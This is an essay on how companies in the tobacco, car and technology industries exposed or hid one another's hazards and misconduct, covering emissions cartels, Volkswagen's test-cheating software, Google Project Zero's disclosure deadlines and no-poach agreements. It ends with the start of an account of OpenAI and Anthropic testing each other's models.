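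Philip Morris backed down. The head of its international business replied that the Dutch advertisement, which had briefly given smokers useful information about a competitor's brand, Barclay, was not company policy. He offered to tell INFOTAB's board so, and to instruct the heads of Philip Morris's national companies that they "must not use anti-smoking activities, statements or programmes for competitive gain".

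In 1987 Philip Morris argued that the international standard test, which resembled the American one, was unsuitable for Barclay. Representatives of the BAT group met in New York and agreed to threaten that, unless the attacks stopped, they would tell consumers that machine figures did not accurately show what people took in from any ventilated cigarette. This would have hurt BAT's own brands, but Philip Morris had just as much to lose. Brown & Williamson had already made this argument in court in 1983, so the threat was to tell smokers directly.

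In 1989 the two sides met near London's Gatwick airport and agreed to drop their public dispute and discuss any changes to the test within another industry organisation. The Justice Department argues that the threat had succeeded. That seems likely, although Philip Morris may also have had less reason to fight because Brown & Williamson had changed the filter and Barclay was losing customers in the United States. For these episodes the Department relied mainly on the companies' documents. It had dropped BAT Industries' 1983 message from its list of racketeering acts after the court ruled that it had no jurisdiction over that company.

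Competitors complained about Barclay's grooves because they could measure the defect, they were losing customers to the brand, and the FTC was willing to act. They kept quiet about compensation, which was the greater danger because it affected every ventilated brand. Public health researchers and government lawyers did most to expose it, and Kessler's 2006 order covered the words "light" and "low tar" on other brands too.

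### Complaints about unauthorised vapes

Cigarette makers have complained more freely about vapes, which heat a nicotine liquid instead of burning tobacco. US law requires a company to get FDA authorisation before selling a new vape, but by 2023 American shops were selling many unauthorised disposable vapes, most of them from China. In February 2023 R.J. Reynolds's vape company petitioned the FDA to crack down on disposables. That October it asked the US International Trade Commission, which can block imports, to keep out Elf Bar and other brands. The same month NJOY, a vape maker owned by Philip Morris USA's parent, Altria, sued 34 manufacturers, distributors and retailers.

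These complaints did not clear the market. In September 2025 federal officials announced that they had seized 4.7 million unauthorised vapes in Chicago.

The complaints resemble the drug makers' suits against pharmacies that copied weight-loss injections. Anyone can check whether the FDA has authorised a vape. The sellers were taking customers from the companies that complained, and they knew no secrets about cigarettes that could embarrass those companies. But a vape's lack of authorisation does not show how dangerous it is. Some unauthorised vapes may well be more dangerous than authorised ones, yet vapes generally expose users to far fewer toxic substances than the cigarettes that Reynolds and Altria sell legally.

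## Car makers: emissions agreements, a confession and a complaint

Exhaust fumes, like cigarette smoke, do harm that people rarely connect with a particular brand. A car maker usually gains little by making cleaner cars than the law requires, and competition authorities have accused car makers of agreeing not to try. The main cases concern smog equipment in the United States, diesel exhaust in Europe, and recycling in the EU and the UK.

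### Smog equipment in the United States

In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. It charged that they had conspired since 1953 to "eliminate all competition among themselves" in developing, making and installing pollution control equipment, as quoted in *Smelly Business* by the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader. *Autos*, Time's news report on the suit, noted that the federal government had itself encouraged the companies to work together on such devices. The government now alleged that they had used this cooperation to delay the devices.

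A 1955 agreement gave each company the right to use the others' pollution control patents. A company that invented a better device would have had to share it, so companies could expect no advantage over competitors from research. Sharing patents can also spread a good invention faster, which is presumably why the government had favoured cooperation.

The clearest sign that the car makers could have moved faster came from independent parts makers. In 1964 the car makers told California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. That June the state approved four devices from the parts makers, so new cars would soon have to carry one. Within weeks the car makers announced that they would have their own devices ready for the 1966 models. The parts makers had devices to sell and were not part of the patent agreement.

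No court tested the government's case. A grand jury investigated for 18 months without indicting anyone, and the companies then negotiated for eight months over a consent decree, a settlement that a judge approves and can enforce. According to the U.S. District Court's opinion in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970), states, counties and cities tried to block the settlement because they wanted a judgment or an admission of liability that would help them claim damages. The companies refused to settle on those terms, and the court approved the decree in October 1969 without an admission.

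The harm is also uncertain. In later suits for damages, the plaintiffs conceded that they were not trying to prove any specific delay, according to a 1973 ruling, *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*.

The decree barred the companies from sharing confidential information about emission controls. It also barred them from conspiring to present a united front to regulators on safety and emission standards, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). If every company gives a regulator the same estimate, the regulator cannot tell that one of them could do better. In 1981 the Justice Department agreed to let the restrictions lapse, but a judge withdrew his approval because the Department and the companies had skipped a required procedure.

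### Small tanks for diesel exhaust

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help to form smog. Many diesel cars remove them by injecting a urea solution, sold as AdBlue, into the exhaust. Injecting more AdBlue removes more of the gases but empties the tank sooner. A larger tank lasts longer but takes up more space.

Engineers from Daimler, BMW, Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche, the last three in the Volkswagen group, met regularly as the "circle of five". According to *For the first time the European Commission fines car manufacturers for collusion*, a note by the law firm Portolano Cavallo, they agreed on 25 June 2009 to use small AdBlue tanks of 8 to 10 litres in Europe, enough for about 10,000 km. They also told each other how much AdBlue they expected their cars to use.

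The size of a car's AdBlue tank and the distance between refills limit how much nitrogen oxide the car can remove from its exhaust. Chemically, a litre of AdBlue can remove at most about 540 grams of nitrogen oxides, so ten litres spread over 10,000 km remove at most 0.54 grams per kilometre. The EU limit that took effect for new models in 2014 was 0.08 grams. An engine that produces 0.5 grams per kilometre could meet that limit, but one that produces 1 gram on a fast motorway would still emit at least 0.46 grams, nearly six times the limit, unless the driver refilled sooner. Any of the five car makers could have offered a bigger tank and advertised cleaner exhaust, and the agreement removed the risk that one of them would.

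In July 2021 the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, fined Volkswagen €502 million and BMW €373 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. According to the Commission's press release, reproduced in EACCNY's *Antitrust*, the companies had the technology to clean emissions better than the law required and avoided competing on it for over five years. The Commission cut the fines by 20% because it had never before treated an agreement purely about technical development as a cartel.

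BMW accepted its fine but described the offence as "excessive transparency" about tanks and consumption. BMW Group's *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers* stresses that the Commission had dropped most of its original charges. The Commission did drop, for lack of evidence, a charge about particle filters for petrol cars. It also did not decide whether the companies' cars met the legal limits.

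The companies had many legitimate reasons to meet. In a letter sent on the day of the 2021 decision in *Case AT.40178*, European Commission officials listed the kinds of cooperation they saw no reason to act against. These included a standard filler neck, quality standards for AdBlue and a shared software platform for dosing it. The companies could also prepare a common position on future emission laws, provided they did not use it to coordinate what they sold. The American decree of 1969 had been stricter about such joint positions.

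### How competitors kept recycling quiet

The recycling cartel left an unusually full written record of how competitors silence one another, though it did not concern a danger to health. EU law requires manufacturers to show that at least 85% of a new car by weight can be reused or recycled, and that at least 95% can be recovered, a figure that also counts material burned for energy.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) quotes years of emails and minutes in its decision, *Anti-competitive conduct in relation to vehicle recycling and advertising of recycling-related features* (2025). The decision dates the agreement to two meetings on 29 May 2002, where participants heard that recycling was "no competitive issue". A note of a meeting that the German car maker Opel attended around then advised producers whose figures exceeded the targets to recalculate those figures until they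 were close to 85% and 95%.

The companies feared stricter laws. At a meeting in November 2005, participants noted that if one manufacturer showed off excellent figures, "it might bounce back to all manufacturers" as higher targets. Their European trade association, ACEA, asked them not to give the authorities that approve new cars "a very optimistic image", which meant keeping regulators from learning how easily they could comply.

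In June 2007 the car makers wrote the arrangement down in an "ELV Charta" (ELV stands for end-of-life vehicle), which committed them to avoid a "competitive race" in publishing recycling figures. Renault insisted on an exception so it could keep advertising how much recycled material its cars contained.

Staff watched for breaches and complained about them, much as the Supreme Court expected competitors to do in the POM Wonderful case, but they complained to each other.

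- In May 2007 they found a video on Renault's website that claimed 95% recyclability. The minutes record that this put the common position "at risk", and Renault's representative agreed to ask for a correction.
- In January 2011 a Ford employee wrote to a counterpart at Nissan about a press release that called the Nissan Leaf, an electric car, 99% recyclable. He explained that the industry had agreed never to state more than 85%, so as not to encourage legislators to raise the requirement. Nissan later replaced the figure in Europe with a more general claim.
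- In 2010 a Jaguar Land Rover employee warned colleagues that a breach would bring "company censure" from an ACEA committee.

The companies also kept quiet when customers asked. In 2007 an importer of Mitsubishi pickup trucks was competing for an order from a buyer who wanted to know about recyclability. A Mitsubishi employee objected that revealing the "real maximum possible figure" would make the gentleman's agreement meaningless.

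The employees had a serious defence. One from Ford told the CMA that everything in a car is recyclable if someone spends enough time and money separating it, so a company could raise its figure without changing the car. The Leaf's 99% figure used the Japanese definition, which counts material burned for energy. If the figures meant so little, buyers may not have lost much. But in its email to Nissan, Ford gave the risk of tougher law as its reason and did not mention accuracy. A manufacturer worried about misleading figures could have asked for a better definition, which would have let buyers compare cars.

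The same companies also agreed not to pay the firms that dismantled old cars. On 1 April 2025 the European Commission fined 15 manufacturers and ACEA about €458 million, of which Volkswagen's share was the largest at €127.7 million, according to Wheels Within Wales' *€458m fines for 15 car makers over scrappage cartel*. The UK fined ten manufacturers and two trade associations £77.7 million on the same day. The CMA made no finding on whether the agreements had affected competition or customers, according to its *Car industry settles competition law case*.

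### What a confession is worth

Mercedes-Benz, which belonged to Daimler when the diesel case began, took part in the recycling agreement and escaped a fine by reporting it too. The truck maker MAN had done the same in a separate cartel. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, truck makers in that cartel colluded for 14 years on prices and on passing the cost of stricter emission rules to their customers.

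| Agreement | Began | First member to report it | Years until the report | Approximate EU fine avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck prices and the cost of emission rules | 1997 | MAN, 2010 | 13 | €1.2 billion |
| Diesel exhaust cleaning | 2009 | Daimler, 2014 | 5 | €727 million |
| Recycling | 2002 | Mercedes-Benz, 2019 | 17 | €35 million |

The EU had offered leniency since 1996, so each of these companies could have reported its cartel from the start. They waited, as the laboratory players did while they trusted their partners. The offer seems to have worked only after a company began to doubt that the secret would last.

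The truck cartel case may have made Daimler doubt that its rivals would stay silent. Officials searched the truck makers' offices in January 2011, after MAN had reported the cartel, and Daimler eventually paid about €1 billion. Anyone at Daimler following the case could see how much a company could lose by not confessing first. In 2014 Daimler went to the authorities about its meetings with other German car makers, according to The Irish Times' *Volkswagen, Daimler in crisis meetings over cartel claims*. Volkswagen followed in July 2016, ten months after its diesel scandal broke, when investigators were already going through its files. It got 45% off its fine, probably saving several hundred million euros. BMW did not qualify for a leniency discount.

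The diesel agreement ended on 1 October 2014, the same year Daimler reported it, so the confession may have stopped it. By then the companies had been designing cars around small tanks for five years. The recycling agreement had ended two years before Mercedes-Benz reported it in September 2019, so that confession could only lead to punishment for the companies and warn others. It came five months after the Commission formally charged Daimler in the diesel case. Lawyers who had spent years going through the company's files may have found evidence of the recycling agreement, though no published document confirms this.

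Once one company has confessed, the others usually hurry to do the same. Stellantis, Mitsubishi and Ford applied for leniency in the recycling case only after officials raided the industry in March 2022, according to the Commission's release in Auto Recycling World's *Commission fines car manufacturers and association €458 million*. Their evidence helped the Commission prove a cartel it already knew about.

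No American car maker confessed in the smog case. This is unsurprising, since the Justice Department had no leniency policy for companies until 1978. Officials in Los Angeles, who had been fighting smog since the 1940s, did the most to persuade the federal government to investigate.

The Commission found no sign that the companies had coordinated cheating on emission tests, so Daimler would have gained no immunity by reporting Volkswagen's cheating.

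### The cheating that a university found

Since the late 2000s, Volkswagen had been fitting diesel cars with software that recognised an official emission test from signs such as the steering wheel staying still while the wheels turned. The cars cleaned their exhaust properly during a test but much less on the road, which saved the exhaust-treatment fluid AdBlue in some models and reduced wear on the exhaust filter in others.

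The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, found the problem by accident. It expected diesel cars sold in the United States to be clean, because American limits were stricter than European ones, and hoped to use them as an example for Europe. In 2013 it paid West Virginia University less than $100,000 to drive three diesels with emissions-measuring equipment in the boot.

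The Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and the Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW X5, mostly stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens passed the California Air Resources Board's laboratory tests, so the cause was not a simple fault in the exhaust system.

The university published its results in May 2014. California and the federal Environmental Protection Agency asked Volkswagen for an explanation. The company blamed technical problems and recalled about 500,000 cars. California tested the repaired cars in 2015 and found that they were still too dirty. Regulators then threatened not to approve Volkswagen's next diesel models, and in early September the company admitted installing the software. About 11 million cars worldwide had it, according to the law firm Leigh Day, which represents car owners.

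The researchers had no inside information. Car makers routinely buy and examine each other's cars, and several had the same portable equipment, so a competitor could have run this test years earlier. No car maker is known to have reported Volkswagen to the American authorities before the university did.

The evidence that competitors suspected Volkswagen is circumstantial. Volkswagen sold a small diesel in the United States that appeared to meet the emissions limits without AdBlue, which other manufacturers found hard to do. Mazda announced a diesel Mazda6 for American buyers, then postponed it repeatedly because it could not combine clean exhaust with the performance it wanted. Its engineers must have wondered how Volkswagen had managed it. But it would have been natural for them to admire Volkswagen's engineering, and laboratory tests would have shown the car to be clean.

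The supplier Bosch, which had delivered the engine control software, knew more. German newspapers reported in 2015 that it had warned Volkswagen as early as 2007 that using the test-recognition function in cars for sale would be illegal. Volkswagen was one of Bosch's largest customers, and Bosch did not take its warning to a regulator.

Competitors who did suspect Volkswagen of cheating had reason to worry about their own diesels. After the scandal, the British government tested 37 popular diesel models on the road and found that their emissions averaged about six times the laboratory limit. It found no other manufacturer using software like Volkswagen's, but many had programmed their cars to clean the exhaust less in cold weather, which they said protected the engine. In 2020 Daimler agreed to pay about $1.5 billion to settle American claims that its diesels contained undisclosed emission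 software, without admitting wrongdoing.

A car maker that published road tests of a Volkswagen would have encouraged others to run the same tests on its own cars. The German manufacturers also risked damaging their shared reputation, as the fall in their sales after 2015 showed. Cigarette makers had kept quiet about compensation for similar reasons.

This explanation fits BMW least well. Its X5 did well in the American tests, so BMW might have gained from a comparison. But the X5 was a large luxury car that shared few buyers with the Jetta, and BMW also sold diesels in Europe, where limits were looser and road test results were more embarrassing for the whole industry.

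### Great Wall's complaint against BYD

Great Wall Motor took the risk that the German companies avoided. On 11 April 2023 it reported two plug-in hybrids made by BYD, the Qin Plus and the Song Plus, to the three Chinese authorities for the environment, industry and market regulation. It made the complaint public on 25 May.

The complaint concerned petrol vapour from the fuel tank, which contains hydrocarbons that help to form smog. An ordinary petrol car traps the vapour in a canister of charcoal, which the engine sucks clean as it runs. A plug-in hybrid can drive for days on its battery, so the canister may fill up and let vapour escape. Manufacturers can prevent this by fitting a stronger, sealed tank that holds the vapour under pressure. Great Wall said that BYD had used ordinary tanks, which are cheaper, and that the two models were suspected of breaking China's emission standard.

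Great Wall had bought the cars and commissioned laboratory tests. Testers can measure evaporation without seeing the manufacturer's files. They shut a parked car in a sealed chamber, warm and cool it as the weather would, and measure the hydrocarbons that collect in the air.

BYD called the results invalid. It said that Great Wall had bought, stored and delivered the cars itself, with no independent party to confirm that nobody had tampered with them. It also pointed out that the standard requires a car to have covered 3,000 km before the test, while these had covered only a few hundred. The mileage objection has some technical merit, because new plastics and tyres release hydrocarbons that could raise the reading, but it does not prove that the cars would have passed after 3,000 km. BYD said that its cars met the standard, invited the authorities to investigate and reserved the right to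 sue.

The authorities could have settled the dispute by buying a few cars from dealers and repeating the test, which takes days. By the middle of 2025 they had announced no finding on either model. They may have tested the cars without publishing the result, or privately asked BYD for changes. Buyers of more than a million such cars were left with only the two companies' conflicting claims.

Great Wall had a commercial motive. BYD was the country's leading maker of plug-in hybrids, Great Wall's own sales had fallen sharply early that year, and it already fitted the more expensive tanks to its own hybrids. A ruling against BYD would have raised BYD's costs and left Great Wall's unchanged, like the safety standards in Salop and Scheffman's model. Using the more expensive tanks also made Great Wall a well-placed accuser, since it knew how much the cheaper tank saved and could pass the same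 test itself.

Six weeks after the complaint became public, Great Wall, BYD and 14 other manufacturers signed a pledge at an industry forum in Shanghai to compete fairly and to avoid "abnormal pricing" and exaggerated marketing. Two days later the industry association withdrew the wording on prices because it conflicted with competition law. The dispute resumed in May 2025, when Great Wall's chairman, Wei Jianjun, warned that the car industry already had its own Evergrande, the Chinese property developer that had collapsed under its debts. Wei named no company, but many people thought he meant BYD, and a BYD executive publicly rejected the comparison.

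### What a business partner can see

Nissan found false fuel economy data at Mitsubishi Motors because it was selling cars that Mitsubishi made. The two companies developed very small cars together for the Japanese market, and Mitsubishi built them for both brands. In 2015 Nissan tested the existing model while preparing its successor and got fuel economy results that did not match Mitsubishi's.

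The difference came from running resistance, the drag of air and tyres on a moving car. Fuel economy tests take place on rollers, which the tester sets to imitate this drag. Japanese officials relied on the manufacturer's figure for the drag. Mitsubishi had supplied one that was too low, which made its cars look 5 to 10% more economical than they were.

Nissan raised the matter with Mitsubishi, which publicly admitted the manipulation in April 2016. It affected 625,000 cars, 468,000 of them with Nissan's badge. Keeping quiet was risky for Nissan because it would have had to answer to those customers if the truth had come out some other way. Nissan's position was therefore different from that of an ordinary competitor, or of Bosch, whose name was not on the Volkswagens.

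Other makers of small cars could have measured a Mitsubishi's running resistance themselves by letting the car coast to a stop on a test track. None is known to have reported a problem. Suzuki, one of the largest, admitted a month after Mitsubishi that it had also used improper methods to measure running resistance, on more than two million cars. It said its published fuel economy figures were accurate.

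Nissan later profited from the scandal. Mitsubishi's share price roughly halved after the admission, and in May 2016 Nissan agreed to buy 34% of the company for about $2.2 billion, at little more than half the earlier share price. There is no sign that Nissan planned this when it ran its tests, and it lost sales while both companies had stopped selling the affected cars. In July 2018 Nissan admitted that its own inspectors in Japan had altered exhaust and fuel economy measurements on new cars.

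## Technology companies: security flaws, smear campaigns and hiring pacts

Nissan found Mitsubishi's false figures because it was testing a car that Nissan itself sold. Google, by contrast, has a permanent team, Project Zero, that looks for faults in other companies' products as well as its own. Since 2014 the team has searched widely used software, including that of competitors such as Apple and Microsoft, for flaws that could let an attacker break into a computer or phone. It reports each flaw privately to the company responsible, then publishes the details after a set period, whether or not the company has fixed the flaw. AI companies have also tested one another's models, but Project Zero has been examining competitors' products for longer.

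### A deadline in place of a regulator

According to Google Project Zero (2019), Google's researchers for more than a decade let the maker of a faulty product decide when to publish details of the flaw. Many repairs took over six months, and some flaws were never fixed. Project Zero instead gave companies 90 days to fix a flaw before it published the details.

No authority has to act on a Project Zero report. The deadline partly makes up for this, because a company that does nothing knows when its customers, and potential attackers, will be able to read about the flaw.

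A software maker can also check the finding itself by running Project Zero's demonstration code on its own machines, which leaves it much less to dispute. BYD, by contrast, disputed Great Wall's vapour tests by objecting to how Great Wall had bought and stored the cars. Schoen (2022), a member of Project Zero, counted 376 flaws that the team reported under the deadline from 2019 to 2021, of which the makers declined to fix only 14.

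Google has commercial reasons to find and report security flaws in other companies' products. People reach its services through other companies' phones and operating systems, and its own products contain other companies' code. Retaliation would also hurt Google less than it would hurt a car maker, because security flaws are usually mistakes and reporting one doesn't accuse anyone of fraud. In October 2017 Microsoft's researchers responded in kind by publishing a flaw in Google's Chrome browser and criticising how Google released its fixes. This probably made Chrome's users safer.

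### How fast companies repair flaws

Schoen published the repair times for each company, including Google.

| Company | Flaws fixed, 2019–2021 | Fixed within 90 days | Average days to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 84 | 87% | 69 |
| Microsoft | 80 | 76% | 83 |
| Google | 56 | 95% | 44 |
| Linux | 25 | 96% | 25 |
| Samsung | 10 | 80% | 72 |
| Oracle | 7 | 43% | 109 |
| All companies and projects | 346 | 85% | 61 |

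The average fell from 67 days in 2019 to 52 in 2021. Most of the improvement came from a mixed group of smaller companies and projects, whose average fell from 63 days to 29. If Apple, Microsoft, Google and Linux had each received the same number of reports in 2021 as in 2019, their combined average would have fallen only from 68 days to 62. Schoen warns that the change among the smaller companies and projects may reflect which products the researchers chose to examine.

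Better evidence comes from comparing reports about the same product over time. Google Project Zero found that one software maker, which it did not name, responded 40% faster at the end of a seven-year period than at the start. By July 2025 the team had reported 2,131 flaws under a deadline and had published only 95 of them before a repair was available.

Even so, the figures may overstate the benefit to users. Project Zero acknowledges that some companies, knowing it will publish, have put its reports ahead of others that came without a deadline. If a more dangerous flaw reported by another researcher has to wait as a result, the deadline makes some users less safe.

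### Microsoft's objection

In January 2015 Google's Project Zero published details of a flaw in a Microsoft product two days before Microsoft planned to release a fix. Microsoft issues its updates on a fixed Tuesday each month and had asked Google to wait until 13 January. In Microsoft's *A Call for Better Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2015), Chris Betz, head of its security response centre, wrote that Google's decision felt "less like principles and more like a 'gotcha'". He argued that researchers should keep details private until a fix is ready. He added that it would be wrong for Microsoft's own staff to find flaws in competitors' products, press for a fix by a deadline and then publish information that criminals could use.

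Betz reported that when researchers disclose flaws privately, attackers exploit almost none of them before the repair comes out, but exploit far more of the flaws that become public first. Some flaws become public early because attackers are already using them, so publication did not cause all of the difference. Microsoft allowed exceptions to its own rule, including for makers that did not respond.

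A month later, Google added a 14-day grace period for companies that had already scheduled a repair, and moved weekend deadlines to the next working day (Google, 2015). The disputed publication was on Sunday 11 January, so under the new rules Google would have waited until the repair came out on Tuesday. Willis (2020) wrote that the grace period came out of discussions with several software makers. Microsoft's complaint therefore improved the arrangement without ending it, which seldom happened in the disputes between drug or car companies.

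### Does the deadline bind Google?

In July 2025 Project Zero began naming the company and the product within about a week of reporting a flaw. Willis (2025) explained that companies that build a supplier's code into their own products often learn too late that the code needs repair. In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, the security expert Schneier (2025) liked the extra pressure on companies but thought that an announcement with no indication of severity could cause needless panic. He also pointed out that Google benefits when people lose confidence in competitors' products.

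Google Project Zero publishes Google's own delays in fixing flaws, which is some evidence that the team does not exist to embarrass competitors. On 3 November 2026, its *Reporting Transparency* page listed six flaws that had passed their deadline without a repair, and five of them were in Android or in Google's Pixel phones. In Project Zero's figures for 2025, three flaws in BigWave, a video component of Pixel phones, took about 200 days to fix, while no Microsoft flaw took longer than 103 days.

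The researchers may apply the same rules to every company after reporting a flaw and still examine some companies more closely than others. Of the 44 flaws still within their deadline that day, 33 were Apple's and three were Google's. The imbalance may be innocent, because most of the Apple flaws were in the same software for handling images, and a method that finds one such flaw often finds more. But nobody outside Google reviews which products the researchers examine.

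### Shorter deadlines from 2027

On 13 November 2026, Project Zero replaced its rules (Silvanovich, 2026, *Policy and Disclosure*). The team will now publish every flaw 90 days after reporting it, and this deadline will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. The team dropped the grace period it had added after Microsoft's complaint and the extra 30 days it had given users to install a repair. It will still follow a separate policy for flaws that attackers are already using, and may make rare exceptions for hardware.

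The reason is that AI language models help attackers find flaws and use a repair to work out how to attack people who haven't installed it, so secrecy protects users for less time. The models have also sped up Project Zero, which now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, so negotiating over each one has become unmanageable.

The change weakens an argument the team made in 2019, when it defended publishing unrepaired flaws partly because turning a report into a working attack took a lot of skill and money. If models make this easy and cheap, publishing before a repair is more dangerous than it was. Companies made this point to Silvanovich and warned that some of them might stop trying to meet a deadline they could not keep. She agreed that a sudden change could harm users, so the team is shortening the deadline in steps.

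Project Zero's 30-day deadline will be hard to meet. By early November 2026, companies and open-source projects had closed 57 of the flaws the team reported that year, 36 of them within 60 days but only 19 within 30. Unless they speed up, the team will publish most flaws before a repair exists.

### Facebook's anonymous complaint about Google

In 2011, Facebook secretly attacked Google's handling of personal data. It hired the public relations firm Burson-Marsteller, which urged journalists to write about Social Circle, a feature that used people's online connections to add to Google's search results. One of the firm's employees offered to help Christopher Soghoian, a graduate student known for his work on privacy, write an article against the feature. When the firm refused to tell Soghoian who its client was, he posted the emails online. The journalist Dan Lyons then worked out that the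 client was Facebook (Ortutay, 2011, *Facebook-Google rivalry intensifies with PR fiasco*).

The accusation does not seem to have been well founded. The firm alleged that Social Circle broke Google's privacy agreement with the FTC, according to Silicon UK's *Facebook Attempted To Smear Google Over Privacy*. Soghoian thought this was a wild exaggeration. A news report quoted in Techdirt's *Facebook Caught Hiring PR Firm To Smear And Attack Google* (2011) called a similar pitch to USA Today "largely untrue". Marc Rotenberg, who led the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, thought other problems were more pressing, including Facebook's habit of encouraging people to share more than they realised.

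Facebook denied intending a smear but conceded that it should have raised the matter openly. It probably avoided doing so because of its own privacy record. That November, it settled FTC charges that it had deceived users about privacy. Facebook also had a commercial reason to complain, because Google was using information from Facebook accounts.

No regulator is known to have acted over Social Circle. Google did break its agreement with the FTC in another way, by bypassing settings in Apple's Safari browser that blocked tracking. Jonathan Mayer, a graduate student at Stanford University, exposed this in February 2012, and Google paid $22.5 million that August. Apple competed with Google in phones but was not the one to expose the problem.

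### Oracle and Microsoft's friends

Oracle's secret investigation of Microsoft produced an allegation that was largely true. In June 1999, while the US government was suing Microsoft for abusing its monopoly, the Independent Institute, a Californian research group, ran full-page newspaper advertisements defending Microsoft, signed by 240 academics. Oracle, which competed with Microsoft in business software, hired a detective agency, Investigative Group International, to investigate the institute.

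That September the New York Times reported that Microsoft had paid for the advertisements, citing internal documents supplied by an unnamed adversary of the company. Microsoft and the institute then acknowledged that Microsoft had covered most of the cost, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pro-Microsoft Ads Were Funded by Software Giant* (1999). One of the economists who had signed told the New York Times he would not have done so had he known. The Independent Institute (2000) insisted that it had paid from its general funds and that Microsoft's support had not affected its views. Its views may well have been unaffected, since it had opposed such lawsuits for years, but readers of the advertisements would still have wanted to know about Microsoft's funding.

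The methods were less defensible than the findings. In June 2000 a woman twice offered cash to cleaners for the rubbish of another pro-Microsoft group, the Association for Competitive Technology, but they refused. CBS News' *Oracle Hired Firm To Eye Microsoft Allies* put the offer at $1,200. Two Microsoft-backed groups also reported stolen laptops, according to FreedomWorks' *Oracle Hired a Detective Agency To Investigate Microsoft’s Allies*, a copy of a New York Times report. Oracle said it had told the detectives to stay within the law and knew of the offer for the rubbish only from press reports. Nobody has shown that its detectives stole anything.

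When the story came out on 28 June, Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, told reporters that the company had set out to expose Microsoft's "covert activities". Microsoft retaliated by naming four organisations that Oracle had funded or supported, according to *Oracle CEO rips into Gates* (Kleinbard, 2000). A columnist in Computerworld thought the affair had backfired, because journalists spent more time on Oracle's ethics than on Microsoft's money.

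Oracle's detectives exposed the hidden funding of an argument too late to affect the trial much. The judge had ordered Microsoft's break-up three weeks earlier, on evidence about how Microsoft treated its competitors. An appeals court overturned that order in 2001, and Microsoft settled with the government later that year. The hidden funding was worth knowing about, but it did not put any user of Microsoft's software at risk.

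### Complaints about market power

Technology companies often complain openly to competition authorities. In November 2009 Foundem, a small British price comparison site, told the European Commission that Google was pushing Foundem far down its search results while displaying its own comparison service prominently. Foundem could see this by running a search, and it was losing most of its visitors.

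The Commission opened an investigation in November 2010. It spent several years trying to negotiate a settlement that Google's competitors said would not help them, then brought formal charges in 2015. In June 2017 it fined Google €2.42 billion, having found that even the highest-ranked competing service appeared on average only on the fourth page of results. Google lost both its appeals, the second in September 2024, nearly 15 years after the complaint. Foundem, which had closed its site in 2016, received none of the fine and had to sue Google separately for damages.

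In March 2011 Microsoft also complained to the Commission about Google. The two settled their patent disputes in 2015, and in April 2016 they agreed to withdraw their complaints against each other worldwide. Such agreements are legal, but they deprive regulators of a well-informed complainant for reasons unrelated to whether the complaints were true. The Foundem case continued because other companies were pressing it and the Commission had already gathered its own evidence.

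These complaints mostly concern market power because the Commission can order a dominant company to stop shutting out competitors, which directly helps the company that complained. If Foundem had discovered that Google was endangering users, competition law would have given it little to ask for, and a remedy that made Google safer might not have sent Foundem any visitors. Competition authorities can sometimes consider harm to users. Germany's authority ruled in 2019 that Facebook had abused its dominance by combining people's data without proper consent, but it had opened that case on its own initiative.

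Complaints can also target protective measures. In 2020 French advertising associations complained about a new Apple rule that made apps ask permission before tracking people. In March 2025 the French competition authority fined Apple €150 million. The authority accepted the rule's privacy aim but objected to how Apple applied it, which treated other companies' apps more strictly than Apple's own. The advertisers may have been right about the unfairness, but they also stood to lose money if fewer people agreed to be tracked.

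### Agreements not to recruit each other's staff

Several of these companies had meanwhile secretly agreed not to approach each other's employees, the people who knew most about them, with unsolicited job offers. The agreements were between pairs of companies and began by 2005. Apple had one with Google, which had others with Intel and Intuit. In September 2010 the US Justice Department sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and the film studio Pixar over such agreements, and settled with them the same day. It sued another studio, Lucasfilm, that December.

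Apple and Google kept to their hiring pact even after Google's Android system began competing with the iPhone in 2008. As with the car makers' recycling pact, each company watched for breaches and complained privately. In March 2007 Apple's chief executive, Steve Jobs, wrote to his Google counterpart, Eric Schmidt, that a Google recruiter had contacted an Apple engineer. Google dismissed the recruiter, and Jobs replied to the news with a smiley face.

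The settlement with the government banned such agreements for five years, without a fine or an admission of guilt. Employees then sued on behalf of about 64,000 people. The companies paid $435 million in all, or less than $7,000 per person before lawyers' fees. None of the companies is known to have reported the others.

In 2008 Facebook refused a request from Google to limit its hiring. By 2011 it had hired scores of Google's engineers and executives, which Ortutay calls a key reason for the 10% raise Google gave its staff that year. The raise gives some idea of how much the agreements saved the companies that made them.

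The emails in the case are about pay and the loss of good staff, and nothing suggests that the companies wanted to hide hazards. But such pacts probably also make hazards harder to find. Employees exposed far more of the frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied than competitors did. An engineer who changes jobs knows which problems the old employer tested for and which it ignored, and can compare the two companies' practices. The effect is limited, because staff could still apply for jobs on their own initiative, and confidentiality agreements restrict what they may tell a new employer.

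In August 2007 Jobs proposed to Palm, a smartphone maker, that neither company hire the other's employees, and suggested that Palm might otherwise face lawsuits over Apple's patents. Palm's chief executive, Edward Colligan, refused, answering that the proposal was "likely illegal". There is no sign that Palm informed the authorities, although it had evidence against a direct competitor and no wrongdoing of its own to admit. The exchange became public in January 2013, through the employees' lawsuit.

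## What AI companies have done about one another's conduct

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to run their own safety tests on each other's public models, whereas Google's Project Zero tests competitors' software without asking them. Both AI companies published their findings on 27 August. According to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025), they wanted to understand problems that their own tests might have missed.

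### Testing each other's models by agreement

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. The two Claude models, as well as o3 and o4-mini, can reason, meaning they work through a problem in writing before they answer.

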